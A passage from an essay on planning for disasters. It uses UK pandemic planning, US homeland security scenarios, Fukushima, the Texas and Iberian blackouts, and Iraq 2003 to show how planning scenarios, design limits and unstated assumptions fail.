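Having a single worst case also seems to have hampered decisions once the virus was spreading. Mark Sedwill, then head of the civil service, told the Inquiry that the government had been slow to act because it concentrated on how likely the worst case was and too little on what was likely to happen (Civil Service World, *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*). All four UK governments knew that up to 80 per cent of the population might be infected in the worst case, yet Hallett's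 second report called February 2020 a "lost month" (quoted in Civil Service World, *Covid Inquiry*). Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, had warned ten years earlier that people might mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction.

### What the government changed

Hallett recommended that the four governments stop relying on a single reasonable worst-case scenario for each kind of risk and assess a wider range of scenarios. She also wanted them to consider prevention, combinations of emergencies, the effects on vulnerable people and the country's actual capacity to respond.

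The UK Government (2025) replied in January 2025 that it agreed planning should not rest "in isolation" on one such scenario, and that Cabinet Office guidance already required departments to generate several. But it kept the reasonable worst case as the benchmark for building general response capabilities and promised only to mention variations more prominently. Its most substantial promise was to pilot, by 2026, a method that assesses how prepared the country is for a risk instead of how likely the risk is. In a progress report that July, the UK Government (2025) said it had begun work on the pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering, which had recommended the idea in 2021.

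A coronavirus pandemic now has its own entry in the UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment*, the UK Health Security Agency's first overall assessment of health threats. Each threat still gets a reasonable worst-case scenario, but Pulse Today, a magazine for family doctors, reports separate ones for influenza and a novel coronavirus. In the influenza scenario, more than half the population falls ill over several waves, according to The Star's *Pandemic respiratory infections remain greatest threat to UK health security* (2026).

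The 2026 National Risk Register covers a pandemic of "disease X", an unknown pathogen, in which half the population falls ill. The guide to the register notes that the true share could be higher or lower. In the version of the scenario that the Cabinet Office has published online, 4 per cent of people with symptoms need hospital care and 2.5 per cent die. Those are the upper figures from the 2011 influenza strategy, and multiplying half the population by 2.5 per cent also gives the 750,000 and 820,000 deaths in the old assessments. Officials no longer name influenza or assume how the disease spreads, but they have kept influenza's severity and still leave out the effect of countermeasures.

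This is an improvement, since nobody reading the new scenario would conclude that only influenza can cause a pandemic. It is less helpful for deciding what to buy, because the right equipment depends on how a disease spreads. The health department has tried to fill that gap by starting work on a response plan for respiratory diseases, with plans to follow for diseases that spread in other ways.

### Fifteen American scenarios, twelve of them about terrorism

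In December 2003 a US presidential directive told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to set a national goal for preparedness against every kind of disaster. DHS started from 15 National Planning Scenarios, which the White House's Homeland Security Council had written. Twelve were terrorist attacks, among them a nuclear bomb, anthrax, plague, nerve agent and a cyber attack. The other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic.

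Officials chose the events for their consequences and did not rank them by probability because they considered the probability of terrorism too uncertain. They left out floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, as well as industrial and transport accidents. They reasoned that responders already had tested ways of handling some of these events, and that the others needed nothing beyond what the 15 scenarios required. Some state and local officials doubted that a list with so many terrorist attacks reflected the risks they faced.

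*Homeland Security* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes how DHS used the list. DHS staff wrote down the tasks that each scenario would require and merged the duplicates, leaving more than 1,600. With state and local responders, they chose about 300 critical tasks and grouped them into 36 capabilities, such as search and rescue or mass vaccination. GAO judged that 30 of the 36 would be useful in any kind of disaster, and DHS officials agreed. The officials also estimated that responders would need about 80 per cent of the tasks whatever the scenario. One expert described the Pentagon on September 11, 2001 as five ordinary jobs in one place: a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control.

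So a lopsided list produced a fairly balanced set of response capabilities, partly because headings such as "planning" and "risk analysis" are broad enough to fit almost any list. The emphasis on terrorism shows in the other six capabilities. All five under "prevention" concern terrorism, for example intelligence analysis and the detection of weapons. GAO's reason was that intelligence can stop a terrorist but nothing can stop a hurricane. Building codes and flood defences prevent much of the damage from hurricanes, but they were not included under prevention. The sixth capability is the protection of critical infrastructure against attack, although GAO pointed out that much of that work, such as fitting shatterproof glass, also protects against storms.

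Federal grants had the same emphasis, with about three of every four dollars that DHS gave first responders in 2005 going to programmes aimed at terrorism. Congress and the president had ordered this emphasis, so the scenarios did not cause it. Of 39 local departments that answered GAO's question, 31 disagreed that DHS's training, exercises and grants covered all hazards. GAO had not chosen a representative sample, but these departments expected floods, hurricanes and wildfires, and wanted equipment they could use for those as well. The scenarios also became the foundation of the national exercise programme, according to the Heritage Foundation's *National Disaster Planning Slowed by Inadequate Interagency Process*, so they influenced what responders rehearsed as well as what they bought.

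Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, a few weeks after GAO finished its report. The government's response failed badly, even though, as Birkland (2009) notes, the country had remade much of its emergency management in reaction to September 11. One of the 15 scenarios was modelled on a hurricane hitting New Orleans, so Katrina is better evidence that listing a scenario does not make a government ready than that the list omitted the wrong things.

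### Whether influenza was a reasonable choice

The obvious defence of the British planners is that they had to choose something, and influenza was the likeliest pandemic. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the risk assessments from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that it was not reasonable to plan for everything and that her unit lacked the capacity for multiple pandemic scenarios. Experts throughout the Western world had ranked influenza first. Hallett accepts that influenza was, and still is, the greatest pandemic risk, and that having a scenario for it was rational.

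Some witnesses went further and called Covid-19 a "black swan", an event planners could not reasonably have foreseen. That claim is much harder to accept, because SARS had spread internationally in 2003, a related coronavirus called MERS had caused outbreaks since 2012, and British officials had rehearsed for MERS in a 2016 exercise called Alice.

The defence justifies putting influenza first on the list, but not planning for influenza alone. If, for illustration, influenza caused six pandemics in ten, it would be the best single guess, but a plan that worked only for influenza would still fail in the other four.

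Likelihood is also a poor guide to choosing a second scenario. The value of a further scenario depends partly on how likely it is and partly on how much it adds to existing preparations. A somewhat worse influenza pandemic might be the next most likely event, but preparing for it would mostly mean more beds and antivirals. A pandemic coronavirus may have been less likely, but preparing for one would have required laboratories, contact tracers and quarantine rules, which the influenza plan lacked. A planner who picks the most likely events from the register may pay for the same preparations several times. The American officials took a better approach when they dropped events whose demands another scenario already covered, even if their choice of which 12 attacks to keep is debatable.

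Some planning mistakes also do more harm than others. A government that prepares to contain a disease that turns out to be uncontainable wastes some money on laboratories and tracers, but if it prepares only to endure a disease it could have contained, many people die unnecessarily. Oliver Letwin, a former minister responsible for resilience, told the Inquiry that concentrating on likelihood was a mistake because very unlikely events can still have huge effects. Vallance and his predecessor, Mark Walport, also thought this focus was a mistake.

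Hallett had the benefit of hindsight, and people who had not acted on the influenza scenario to improve prevention might have ignored a coronavirus scenario in the register too. Influenza had been at the top of the list since 2005, yet the department did not revise its strategy between 2011 and the pandemic. Walport told the prime minister in 2013, and again in 2014, that officials used the risk assessment unevenly when deciding on prevention. In 2017 the board overseeing the next assessment worried that using it to support such decisions might make it less agile.

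Hammond's objection about capacity is strong if every scenario needs its own full plan, but weaker if planners use extra scenarios to check a plan they already have. They can change one feature of the disease at a time, such as how it spreads, whether people pass it on before they feel ill, or which age groups it kills, and check which parts of the plan would fail. Hallett similarly suggests a strategy with a range of responses for diseases that kill from 0.01 to 10 per cent of the people who catch them. An afternoon spent asking what Britain would do if it could contain the virus would have revealed that the country had no system for testing and tracing on a national scale.

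## Deciding how severe the planned-for event should be

After choosing which events to prepare for, planners must decide how severe a version of each to plan for. British officials did this for influenza by planning for a single death toll. Engineers have to be more exact, because a sea wall has a definite height and every extra metre costs money. They set a power plant's limit in advance, as its design basis. In the electricity industry, events in Japan, Texas and Spain have gone past such limits, and official investigators have worked out what happened.

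### How engineers set the limit

For a natural hazard such as flooding, engineers start with records of past events from tide gauges, written chronicles and layers of sediment. They estimate how quickly the yearly probability of a flood falls as its size grows. Then they or their regulator choose a yearly probability low enough to accept, find the flood that matches it, and add a margin. Designers must place or protect every part that matters for safety so that it survives a flood of that height. Where records are sparse, engineers can also simulate earthquakes on known faults and calculate the tsunami each would cause at the site.

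American nuclear plants have to withstand the most severe natural events of about the last 10,000 years, according to the American Nuclear Society (ANS). Tide records don't go back that far, so estimates depend partly on geology, and geologists disagree. *Research for Developing Precise Tsunami Evaluation Methods* (2007), by a committee of Japanese civil engineers, proposed handling such disagreements with a logic tree, in which each branch is a rival assumption weighted by experts. Suppose they give a 30 per cent weight to the theory that a ten-metre wave strikes once in 1,000 years, and 70 per cent to the theory that it never does. The combined probability is 0.3 × 1/1,000, or about one in 3,300 a year. That is about three times as often as a 10,000-year standard allows, even though most of the weight is on the theory that the wave never strikes.

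Engineers call an event with a yearly probability of 1/N an N-year event. The name suggests a timetable, but the event can happen in any year. The chance of at least one such event in T years is

1 − (1 − 1/N)^T

The chance of getting through one year safely, raised to the power T, gives the chance of getting through T years safely. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one event. For a plant that runs for 40 years, the chance of at least one 1,000-year flood is 1 − 0.999^40, or about 4 per cent. For 50 independent sites over the same period, the exponent becomes 2,000 and the chance that at least one site floods is about 86 per cent. Each operator can therefore call the flood unlikely, but the regulator of all 50 sites should expect at least one. For a 10,000-year flood, the two figures fall to 0.4 per cent and 18 per cent.

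Real sites are seldom independent. The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 affected five nuclear plants on the Japanese coast at once. When sites share a hazard, the chance that at least one gets hit is lower than the formula for independent sites gives, but the chance that several get hit together is much higher, and those sites then compete for the same help.

The formula also shows that a record with no extreme event is weak evidence that one can't happen. A 400-year record of waves on a coast has only a 33 per cent chance of including a 1,000-year wave, and about a 4 per cent chance of including a 10,000-year one. An engineer who takes the highest wave on record as the limit will usually set it too low for either standard.

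### Fukushima's wave

*The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (International Atomic Energy Agency, 2015) describes how the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) chose the design tsunami for its Fukushima Daiichi plant in the 1960s. TEPCO used the wave from the 1960 earthquake in Chile, as recorded by a tide gauge at a port 50 kilometres from the plant. It put the seawater pumps on ground 4 metres above the reference sea level and the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 at 10 metres. It relied on a few hundred years of records and made no allowance for rarer events. Later estimates of the tsunami height the plant could face kept rising.

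| Estimate or measurement | Height above reference level |
|---|---|
| Original design basis, 1966 | 3.1 m |
| Re-evaluation, 2002 | 5.7 m |
| Trial calculation, 2008: in front of Units 1 to 4 | 8.4 to 9.3 m |
| Trial calculation, 2008: southern part of the site | 15.7 m |
| Re-evaluation, 2009 | 6.1 m |
| Tsunami height, March 2011 | 13.1 m |
| Level the water reached on the site, March 2011 | 15.5 m |

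The 2002 and 2009 figures came from a method that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had published, which allowed only for earthquakes in places that had already had them, and there was no record of a large one off Fukushima. TEPCO raised its pumps in response to these figures, but the licence still gave 3.1 metres in 2011. Also in 2002, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8 could strike anywhere along the offshore trench, including off Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO had a subsidiary calculate the wave from such an earthquake, which produced the 15.7-metre figure.

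TEPCO's tsunami specialists began studying a breakwater and a sea wall. On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the second most senior manager in the nuclear division, decided instead to ask the civil engineers' society to study the earthquake assessment, and to keep the existing tsunami height until it reported. The journalist Toshihiro Okuyama describes what followed in *TEPCO and its governance* (2026), drawing on later court records. The specialists' own manager saw the decision as "buying time". Another manager, Kazuhiko Yamashita, told prosecutors that he thought it unrealistic to build defences against such a water level, and admitted that he had no particular scientific grounds for rejecting it. In 2009 the specialists proposed a team from several departments to work on defences. Muto's decision had left the water level unsettled, and a colleague objected that the company could hardly ask busy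 manufacturers to design for it.

TEPCO gave the IAEA more defensible reasons. It said that the society's method was the accepted standard and that other utilities used it. It also cited a government disaster council's 2007 decision to leave out a large earthquake off Fukushima, and said the evidence of a great tsunami in 869 needed more study. It pointed to an early probabilistic calculation from 2006, which put the yearly chance of a wave above 10 metres at between one in 100,000 and one in a million.

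The commission that Japan's parliament appointed to investigate the Fukushima accident called the disaster man-made and wrote that it "could and should have been foreseen and prevented" (National Diet of Japan, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, 2012). It thought TEPCO had used a biased probability calculation as grounds for ignoring the need for defences, and that the company feared lawsuits and interruptions to its reactors. It also blamed the regulator, which knew of the risk and left the company to decide whether to act.

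Japanese courts have been more lenient toward the executives. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of Muto and another former executive, according to the anti-nuclear group CNIC's *News Watch*. That June the Tokyo High Court overturned an order for former executives to pay 13 trillion yen in damages. The judges held that nobody could have foreseen a tsunami of that size, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). USALI's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* explains that the High Court treated the 2002 earthquake assessment as one opinion among many. That may be a fair way to decide whether an individual must pay damages, but it is a poor way to choose a design basis because, as the logic tree shows, an operator may need to act on an estimate that most experts think is wrong.

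The executives' defenders have a good point that the 2008 calculation resembles the real event less than the two similar figures suggest. It assumed an earthquake of about magnitude 8.3, but the real one was 9.0, which Japanese scientists had not thought credible in that area. It predicted the highest water at the southern part of the site and no more than 9.3 metres in front of Units 1 to 4, lower than the ground their buildings stood on. A wall designed from it could have been tall in the south and missing on the side facing the sea, where a far higher wave arrived. Watertight doors or generators on higher ground would have depended less on predicting the wave's direction correctly.

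The low estimate was much more harmful because of how the plant failed past its limit. The shaking in 2011 also exceeded what the designers had assumed, but Japanese engineers had built in large margins against earthquakes, and the IAEA found no sign of damage to the main safety features. The parliamentary commission thought that the shaking might have caused some damage to Unit 1. Flooding allows no such margin, because water just below a doorsill does no harm, while slightly higher water can disable everything inside. Engineers call this a cliff-edge effect. At Fukushima the sea destroyed generators, pumps and switchgear in several reactor units at once, so safety systems meant to back one another up failed together, and fuel melted in three reactors. Many nuclear operators have since bought portable pumps and generators for such cases.

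Two other plants on the same coast survived the 2011 tsunami, although their owners had begun with low estimates too. Engineers at Onagawa originally expected a tsunami of 2 to 3 metres but built the main buildings at an elevation of 14.8 metres, and the tsunami there reached 13.8 metres. The owner of Tokai Daini recalculated its tsunami estimate in 2007, using a scenario the local government had drawn up for disaster planning, and decided to put a 7-metre wall around the emergency pumps. The tsunami there reached 5.4 metres, above the company's 2002 estimate of 4.9 metres, and the reactor shut down safely.

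### Texas in the cold

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, assessed whether supply would meet winter demand, but it had no design basis in the nuclear sense. The extreme case in its assessment for the winter of 2020–21 combined a peak demand of about 67,200 megawatts (MW) with about 14,000 MW of power stations out of action, which would have left little spare capacity.

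An arctic front reached Texas in February 2021. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which write and enforce the reliability rules for American grids, jointly investigated the outages that followed. NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* gives their findings, which can be compared with the extreme case.

| | Extreme scenario | February 2021 | Difference |
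|---|---|---|---|
| Peak demand | 67,200 MW | 69,900 MW | 2,700 MW |
| Power stations unavailable | 14,000 MW | 34,000 MW | 20,000 MW |
| Total | 81,200 MW | 103,900 MW | 22,700 MW |

The scenario was therefore short by 2,700 + 20,000 = 22,700 MW, and nearly nine-tenths of the gap came from failed power stations. This sum is rough, because demand set its record on the evening of 14 February, hours before the worst outages, and the 34,000 MW is an average over more than two days. Demand would probably also have gone higher if ERCOT had not begun cutting people off. The sum is still close to the 20,000 MW of demand that ERCOT had to disconnect at the worst moment. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for four days, and at least 210 died, most of them because of the outages.

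Meteorologists warned of the cold from early February, and ERCOT sent notices to power companies on 8 February, but planners had misjudged what cold does to power stations. Many owners had not protected their equipment against freezing. Gas wells and processing plants also froze, and some shut down because they had lost electricity, so gas-fired power stations ran short of fuel. At the lowest point, gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana was less than half the January average. Many gas-fired stations also had contracts that did not guarantee them gas or pipeline space when supplies were tight.

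A planner who assumes that failures are independent will badly underestimate the chance of many happening together. Suppose 20 power stations each have a 10 per cent chance of being out of action on a winter's day. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least half of the stations are out together is about seven in a million. Now suppose that one winter's day in a hundred is so cold that each station has a 50 per cent chance of failing, with slightly lower odds on other days to keep the average at 10 per cent. The chance that at least half are out together rises to about 0.6 per cent, some 800 times higher. The stations are as reliable on average as before, but they now share a cause of failure.

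Texas had also had a warning in February 2011, when a freeze forced operators to cut off customers. Federal investigators then recommended ways to protect plants against the cold, but in September 2021 the chairman of FERC, Rich Glick, said that those recommendations "were not acted on". NERC counts four cold spells in ten years that endangered the region's power supply, in 2011, 2014, 2018 and 2021. The one in 2021 was by far the worst, with unplanned outages more than four times as large as in 2011, but planners had seen severe cold in Texas before.

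### Spain and Portugal lose control of voltage

Grid operators commonly follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to keep running after the loss of any single component, such as one line or one large power station. European operators also share enough fast reserves to replace a sudden loss of 3,000 MW. On 28 April 2025, three groups of generators in southern and western Spain disconnected within about 20 seconds. They had been supplying 355, 727 and 928 MW, about 2,000 MW in all. By 12:33 pm, mainland Spain and Portugal had no power. Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and needed 16 hours to restore supplies, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication.

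The trouble was voltage. Operators have to keep voltage within limits, much as a water company does with pressure in its pipes, and lightly loaded lines tend to push it up. They hold it down by having generators, or devices called shunt reactors, absorb what engineers call reactive power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up an expert panel of 49 people to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's briefing, traces how those defences gave way:

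- Spain allowed voltage on its 400-kilovolt network to rise to 435 kilovolts, against 420 in Portugal, leaving little room before generators disconnected to protect themselves.
- Shortly before the blackout, operators damped unusual swings in the system by an agreed procedure. It worked, but it also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage.
- Operators had disconnected shunt reactors while the voltage was low and had to switch them back by hand. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the capacity was connected.
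- Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage, and some conventional power stations did not give the support that the rules required.

When a generator disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. Automatic defences then cut off customers, the standard remedy for a power shortage, but could not stop the collapse. If anything, disconnecting customers makes excess voltage worse, because it reduces the load on the lines.

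N-1 did not help because operators who apply it check what happens when one component fails and the others stay connected, whereas in Spain each loss caused the next. A stricter rule that allowed for the loss of any two components would have missed this too, unless somebody had also calculated how the losses would affect voltage and when the remaining generators would switch off. That calculation would have needed accurate data on the generators, and the panel found that many protection settings did not comply with the requirements or did not suit the system's needs.

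Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the outage raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewable energy, and that the government and some experts rejected those doubts. The panel found no single cause. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the outage as the first time that a chain of generators disconnecting as voltage rose had led to a blackout in continental Europe. That makes the omission more forgivable than the one in Texas, although engineers already understood each contributing factor.

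### A limit set too low, or a type of failure left out

When an event exceeds a planning limit, it is useful to ask whether a larger number in the same scenario would have led planners to the right preparations. In Texas it mostly would have. If planners had put 34,000 MW of outages into the extreme case, they would have seen that ERCOT might have to disconnect about 20,000 MW of customers in freezing weather, and could have asked which of those customers supplied the gas. In Spain a larger number would not have led to the right preparations. Planners could have raised the sudden loss they kept reserves for from 3,000 MW to 5,000 MW and still pictured a grid with too little power, for which the right response is to cut off customers.

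The planning for Fukushima included a tsunami but underestimated its height. TEPCO's accident manual also assumed that operators could read the reactors' instruments, but the flood cut the power to those too. Planning for a higher wave would have justified a higher wall, but might not have led anyone to ask how to run a reactor without working instruments. International nuclear rules now address both mistakes. The IAEA requires designers to consider accidents "more severe than design basis accidents" and those that "involve additional failures" (quoted in teaching slides from Tokai University, 2025).

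The remedies cost very different amounts. Raising a limit usually means paying for concrete, insulation or spare power stations. Looking for a missing type of failure takes staff time and some unwelcome questions, though fixing one may cost more.

### What a higher limit costs

It makes sense to limit the severity of the event planned for, because each extra metre of sea wall costs money and protects against a rarer wave, and past some point the same money would save more lives elsewhere. In principle, raising the limit is worthwhile when the yearly probability of the newly covered events, multiplied by the loss they would cause, exceeds the yearly cost of preparing for them. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that the 2021 freeze cost the Texan economy between $80 billion and $130 billion. If a freeze like that comes only once in 50 years, the average loss is still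 $1.6 billion to $2.6 billion a year, before counting the deaths. Preparations that prevented half of that loss would justify spending $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion a year.

Weighing the cost of preparation against the expected loss depends on a probability that nobody knows well, so an organisation that dislikes the cost can find a respectable estimate that makes the work unnecessary. The result also depends on who does the calculation. The owner of a Texan power station would have paid for the insulation but borne only a small part of the loss from a blackout. Spanish generators faced no financial penalty for failing to support the voltage. TEPCO did eventually bear an enormous loss, but in 2008 an earthquake had already shut down another of its nuclear plants. Its managers were weighing an expense they were sure to incur against a tsunami that would probably not come in their time. Regulators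 are supposed to correct for this by setting the required severity themselves, but Japan's regulator left it to the company.

Cost is a weaker argument against preparing for events just beyond the limit. Yamashita objected to full defences against a 15.7-metre wave, and he may have been right that they were impractical. But TEPCO then took no interim measures while the experts deliberated, although moving a generator or sealing a door would have cost far less than a sea wall.

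## The assumptions a plan rests on

Some of the planners in the last section picked a sensible event to prepare for but went wrong on something they took for granted. TEPCO's accident manual, for example, relied on instruments that the flood disabled. People seldom write such assumptions into a scenario, because they think of them as facts. The American plan for Iraq in 2003 went wrong in the same way on a far larger scale. The planners expected to defeat Saddam Hussein's army quickly, and the main fighting did last only about three weeks, but they overestimated how much of the Iraqi state would still be working afterwards.

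### What the planners expected in Iraq

US Central Command (CENTCOM), the military headquarters for the Middle East, drew up the plan to invade Iraq under General Tommy Franks. Battle and Blanton (2007), in *Top Secret Polo Step*, published the declassified slides that CENTCOM used in 2002 to brief President George W. Bush and others. According to one slide, 5,000 American troops would be in Iraq in December 2006, 45 months after the invasion. The actual number was about 140,000, according to Salon (2007), and a month later the president asked for 21,500 more. One of the "key planning assumptions" in the August 2002 slides was that a credible provisional government would exist before the invasion began.

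*After Saddam* (2008), a RAND study for the US Army, reports that by early 2003 officials were counting on Iraqis to welcome the invaders, the ministries to keep working and the police to stay at their posts. CENTCOM's planners expected Iraqi army units to surrender intact and then help keep order.

CENTCOM had heard a gloomier view in June 1999, when Franks's predecessor, General Anthony Zinni, held a three-day seminar game called Desert Crossing on what would follow Saddam's fall. More than 70 people took part, from the State and Defense Departments, the National Security Council and the CIA, according to the Hoover Institution. *Post-Saddam Iraq* (Strother, 2006) summarises the declassified report, whose warnings can be compared with the later plan.

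| | Expected in 2002–03 | What happened | Warning in 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American troops | 30,000 to 40,000 by autumn 2003, 5,000 by the end of 2006 | About 140,000 at the end of 2006 | Zinni's plan called for 400,000 for the invasion |
| Order in the streets | Iraqi police and surrendered army units keep it | Both largely dispersed during the fighting, and looting followed | Rival groups might compete for power, with widespread bloodshed |
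| Government | A provisional government before the invasion and working ministries after it | The state collapsed, and the occupiers governed until June 2004 | Iraqis might see a new government as weak or as a servant of foreigners |

The comparison makes Desert Crossing look somewhat better than it should. Its participants discussed both a worst case and a most likely one, so the report lists many possible events, and a reader who knows the outcome notices the ones that happened. Its troop figure may also have been too low. Blanton told CBS News that the game suggested a failed state even with 400,000 troops.

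Zinni says that when he rang CENTCOM before the war and told the staff to look at Desert Crossing again, they had never heard of it. Victor Renuart, one of Franks's senior officers, says the planners considered its conclusions but rejected them because they called for three armoured divisions and CENTCOM wanted to use one. Forgetting a warning would be easier to fix, through better filing, than rejecting it because it requires a bigger army.

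### A backup plan with the same assumptions

RAND's researchers found that officials had prepared no contingency plans in case these assumptions failed. The closest was ECLIPSE II, which the headquarters commanding the ground forces wrote in case the fighting ended in worse conditions than expected. The planners had revised it 15 times by mid-March 2003, but they still assumed that Iraqi officials would keep running local services, and they overestimated how much security the remains of the government would provide.

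The same headquarters worked out how many brigades it needed to keep order. Its staff assumed an effective local police force and counted only the units available to them, so their estimate could not show how many troops Iraq would need without police. Experience in Bosnia and Kosovo suggests about 20 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants, or 500,000 for 25 million Iraqis. Franks had told the president he expected at most 250,000 troops in Iraq at the end of the main fighting, and the force never reached that size.

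In early 2003, staff played through the campaign against a "red team" of colleagues whose job was to find its weak points. By mid-February, some of the staff had concluded that because the invasion was designed to break the regime's means of control, a dangerous period of crime and terrorist infiltration would follow. They wanted to plan how to guard the borders and decide which sites to protect first. Their commander, Lieutenant General David McKiernan, kept the ground plan as it was, because the Iraqi army was still the most immediate threat and he did not have enough troops to prepare for both. He let the staff write ECLIPSE II, but nobody asked him again to move forces.

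McKiernan's choice was defensible given the troops he had, but the size of the force was itself partly based on the assumption in doubt. Rayburn, Sobchak and colleagues explain in *The U.S. Army in the Iraq War*, the army's own history, that planners kept the invasion force small because they trusted American military technology and expected many Iraqis to welcome the troops. Because senior leaders were optimistic, the officers under them lacked the means to guard against a worse outcome.

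Planners did allow for error on two other points. They drew up versions of the invasion plan for "robust", "reduced" and "unilateral" levels of support from other countries, and when Turkey refused to let American ground forces attack from its territory, the invasion went ahead without that front. Officials also wrote detailed relief plans for several kinds of humanitarian emergency involving refugees and shortages of food and medicine. Those emergencies never came, so the plans went mostly unused, as preparations for one possible failure often do.

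They took less care over allied help after the victory. Once Iraq was in disorder, American leaders decided to cut their forces further and tried to hand civil authority to the United Nations or NATO. According to Rayburn and colleagues, terrorist attacks and the growing insurgency made both impossible, and senior leaders were slow to accept this.

### Five steps for testing assumptions

RAND had developed a method for finding such weaknesses for the US Army and published it ten years before the invasion. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) start from an existing plan and ask what has to be true for it to work. They designed the method for times when no single forecast is likely to be right.

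The first step is to list the plan's assumptions, which are all the assertions about the future that underlie it, whether people regard them as judgments or as established facts. Some are stated in the text. Planners find the others by taking each statement of what the organisation will do and asking what it implies about the world. For example, an army that stresses attack over defence must believe something about its enemies. Planners then keep the important assumptions, those whose failure would force significant changes to the plan. When the researchers tried this on a draft of the army's fighting doctrine, they found 23 assumptions, 15 of them stated in the draft. Among the examples they published, the only arguably important assumptions were unstated, including the assumption that American long-range weapons would work.

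The second step is to find which important assumptions could fail within the period the plan covers. Planners look for plausible events that would break each one, taking care not to consider only the probable ones. Outsiders may be better at this step, although people who know the organisation well are best at the first. For the army doctrine, the researchers asked 16 analysts and officers to imagine waking after 30 years asleep and having to advise the army. Each could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world. Their questions, such as whether the United Nations had acquired a strong army of its own, showed which changes they thought would matter.

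The third step is to choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption is weakening. A good signpost is unambiguous and hard for an opponent to fake. The fourth is to define shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, or less likely if the planners would welcome its failure. The fifth is to define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation for the assumption's failure. Hedging takes the most work, because planners have to imagine that the assumption has already failed, make a new plan for that world, and identify what they must do now to keep that plan possible. In the researchers' example of a picnic that might be rained off, clearing a space indoors beforehand is a hedge, while carrying in the table can wait until it rains.

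One business example comes from a former Shell planner and deserves the same caution as the oil-shock story. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for a North Atlantic gas field, which would be profitable only if gas prices stayed high. Cheap Soviet gas was a threat because European governments might lift their informal limit on buying it. The planners watched for Soviet reformers, such as Mikhail Gorbachev, who might open the country to the West. As a hedge, Shell worked harder to reduce the platform's cost.

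Planners cannot take every action on the resulting list, so they ask how soon an assumption might fail, how much warning they would get, and how long each action takes. They can wait for the signpost if the warning would leave enough time to act. Otherwise, they have to consider acting at once.

### The five steps applied to the Iraqi police

Take the assumption that Iraqi police and soldiers would keep order once the government fell.

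1. Is it important? Without them, foreign troops would have to do the job, and the Balkan ratio suggests a force of about 500,000. Few assumptions in the plan mattered more.

2. Could it fail? Police might go home when the government that paid them disappeared. Iraqis might ignore a force that had long been weak and corrupt. The occupiers might disband the army themselves, which they did on 23 May 2003.

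3. What would show it failing? In the first towns they took, coalition troops could have counted how many police reported for work and whether army units were surrendering whole or melting away. These signs would have come late. One version of the war plan allowed 60 days to deploy forces, and the fighting took about three weeks, so any measure that needed more troops had to start before the invasion.

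4. What would make it likelier to hold? The coalition could have broadcast promises of pay to police who stayed at their posts, and settled early which army units it would keep. Franks's staff did hope to build a security force from the better ones. Disbanding the army had the opposite effect, and Rayburn and colleagues count that order among the decisions that made matters far worse.

5. What would help if it failed anyway? Commanders could have listed the buildings to guard first, told their soldiers what to do about looters, and asked allies for military police. They could also have kept reinforcements coming. CENTCOM had planned to keep adding troops until it had met its goals for the period after the fighting, but Franks and the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, halted an armoured division's deployment when coalition forces entered Baghdad. RAND's researchers found that nobody had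 asked the planning staffs about the change.

The list of buildings would have taken a few days of staff work. Reinforcements would have cost a great deal and might not have prevented the insurgency, which also drew on grievances and rivalries that more patrols would not have settled.

### Assumptions that fail together

One weakness of the method that matters here is that it mostly leaves out combined failures. Ten doubtful assumptions can fail in 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 combinations, and Dewar and colleagues advise planners to study each failure separately, because working through the combinations would paralyse them. They make exceptions where a particular combination clearly has special effects.

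In Iraq the fall of the regime broke several assumptions at once. The police left, the ministries stopped working, and the looting that followed made both harder to restore. A planner who considered only the loss of the police might have relied on the ministries to recruit new officers. As with the frozen power stations in Texas, it matters whether the failures share a cause. Planners could ask how many assumptions each event on the list would break, which adds only one question per event and avoids the thousand combinations.

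### Whether the method helps

Dewar and colleagues judged their method by whether planners found it useful, and on that basis they called it a success in the army offices that had adopted it. They did not claim to have shown that it produces better plans. They wrote that this could not be proved in the short term, and that proving it over the years would require running a competing plan alongside the original. Planners' approval is weak evidence that the method improves plans, since managers have also liked scenario exercises that had no measurable effect on their decisions.

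In one reported case, the method produced nothing useful when applied to the army's ranked list of equipment it would buy if money were no object. The list covered almost any future, so it rested on hardly any assumptions worth doubting. Assumptions become visible when planners have to make trade-offs, which suggests testing a plan after the budget has forced some choices and before the organisation has committed to it.

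The Iraq war provides indirect evidence about parts of the method. The Desert Crossing seminar and the ground headquarters' staff each did something like the first two steps, with modest effort, and found serious weaknesses. So careful people could identify the doubtful assumptions beforehand. Neither effort changed the invasion plan much, and a better-organized list of assumptions might not have either.

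### Why leaders avoid writing doubts down

Dewar and colleagues call an unstated assumption "suppressed" when people know of it but prefer not to mention it. Their example from the doctrine is that the United States would still have a separate army in 15 years. They take no position on whether such assumptions should stay unmentioned, but recommend reviewing them now and then, in private if necessary.

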